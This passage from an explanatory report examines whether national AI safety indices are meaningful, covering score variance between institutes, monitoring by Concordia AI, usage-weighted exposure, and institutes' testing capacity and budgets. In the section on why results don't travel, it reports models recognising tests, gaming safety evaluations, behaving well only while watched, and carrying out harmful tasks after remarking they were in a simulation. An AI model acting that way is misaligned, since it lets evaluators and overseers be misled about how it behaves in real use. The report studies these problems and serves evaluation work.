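That is 11 percentage points, more than the 9.7-point gap. The institutes ran each combination only once, so they couldn't check how much the results vary between runs.

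Differences in how laboratories run a test also affect the scores. In the hacking part of the exercise, one model's average score on a benchmark fell by about 39% when the testers raised the setting that makes its output more random. Faults in the test computers showed up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. On one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. If two countries' institutes published different scores for the same model, the model's safeguards would be only one of several possible explanations.

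The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since turned to common methods, and in July it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to best practice. Its members still have national interests, and CAISI (2026) says it will advocate for American ones in the network's discussions.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Independent organisations can test models from every country on the same terms. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that does this regularly. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on the risk of losing control of AI. A single national score would have hidden both trends by averaging them.

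In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform the month before, so some of the rise may come from changes in method. A monitor in Beijing could be suspected of bias, as CAISI is, but if both found the same fault in the same model, it would be hard to attribute the finding to political bias.

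### Why good test results don't travel well

Few developers publish results on the same safety benchmarks, so outsiders have to run the tests themselves. The trade site AI News, in its account of Stanford's 2026 report, says the rigor of evaluations for harm has fallen further behind what models can do.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation but carried out the harmful task anyway. Better models may instead behave well only while someone is watching. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months. A country's scores could therefore improve while its models' behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

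Results go out of date quickly too. UK AISI has tested models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. CAISI published its comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 on 1 May, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners eight weeks later. An annual index would mostly cover models that developers had already replaced.

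The biggest obstacle for a national score is that most countries use models built elsewhere. Even the United States is affected. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. A fairer measure of a country's exposure would weight each model by its use there:

exposure = share of use × failure rate in the local language, added up over all models

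Suppose 70% of a country's AI use involves a model whose safeguards fail in 10% of tests in the local language, and the other 30% involves a model whose safeguards fail in 30%. The country's exposure, weighted by use, is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 16%. If the same models failed in 5% and 20% of tests in English, an index based on English tests would give 9.5%. The government could lower the 16% figure by steering schools and hospitals towards the first model, even if the country had no AI industry.

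Nobody seems to have the data to calculate this. The House committee says that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track and warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect all the differences in their behaviour and security.

### Can a country run its own tests?

Since test results describe models rather than countries, an index could instead measure whether a country can test models. This would apply even to countries that import all their AI. Membership of the international network is the easiest sign to check, and some index makers already count it.

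But membership is weak evidence of capability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published record of all three joint exercises to code what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated them and reviewed the answers, but the record doesn't show it running a model in any exercise. The record doesn't show Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether the two countries lacked the means to run models or had agreed to do other work.

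Adan and colleagues point out that this division of labour gave the least control over the automated judges to the people best placed to notice when they were unreliable. In the third exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate that lasts several years, but the public record shows no computers of its own for testing. A better indicator than membership would be whether an institute can run a test, repeat it and publish the result without needing anyone's permission.

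Budgets are another possible measure, but even the American figure is disputed. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and calls it too small for the job. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* gives $10 million for CAISI's operations in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two years before, within a wider allocation of $55 million. An index could defensibly use any of these three figures. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to put CAISI on a legal footing, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, roughly seven to ten times its operating budget. Nobody appears to publish an up-to-date comparison of budgets and technical staff across the institutes.

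Money also doesn't guarantee stability or independence. CAISI's new head lost the job in April after four days, and the next director resigned in July after three months, according to Khanna. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter with questions for the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI still published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, but Khanna says it no longer publishes results on censorship by Chinese models. It had earlier found that one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

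Access before release matters more than budget, because a developer can still fix a model that nobody is using yet. Britain's institute depends on companies to submit models voluntarily. In the United States, Khanna cites reports that CAISI removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, which makes its access harder for outsiders to check. The two institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. That left very little time to change anything, and neither government had authority over the company.

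The best sign of testing capacity is probably a fault that testers found, a developer fixed and the testers could no longer reproduce. Such cases are hard for outsiders to count. In October, Concordia AI ran the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense", which may mean Moonshot had tightened the safeguards that failed in July. It is unclear whether the British and American test prompted any such change, and neither institute appears to have published a retest.
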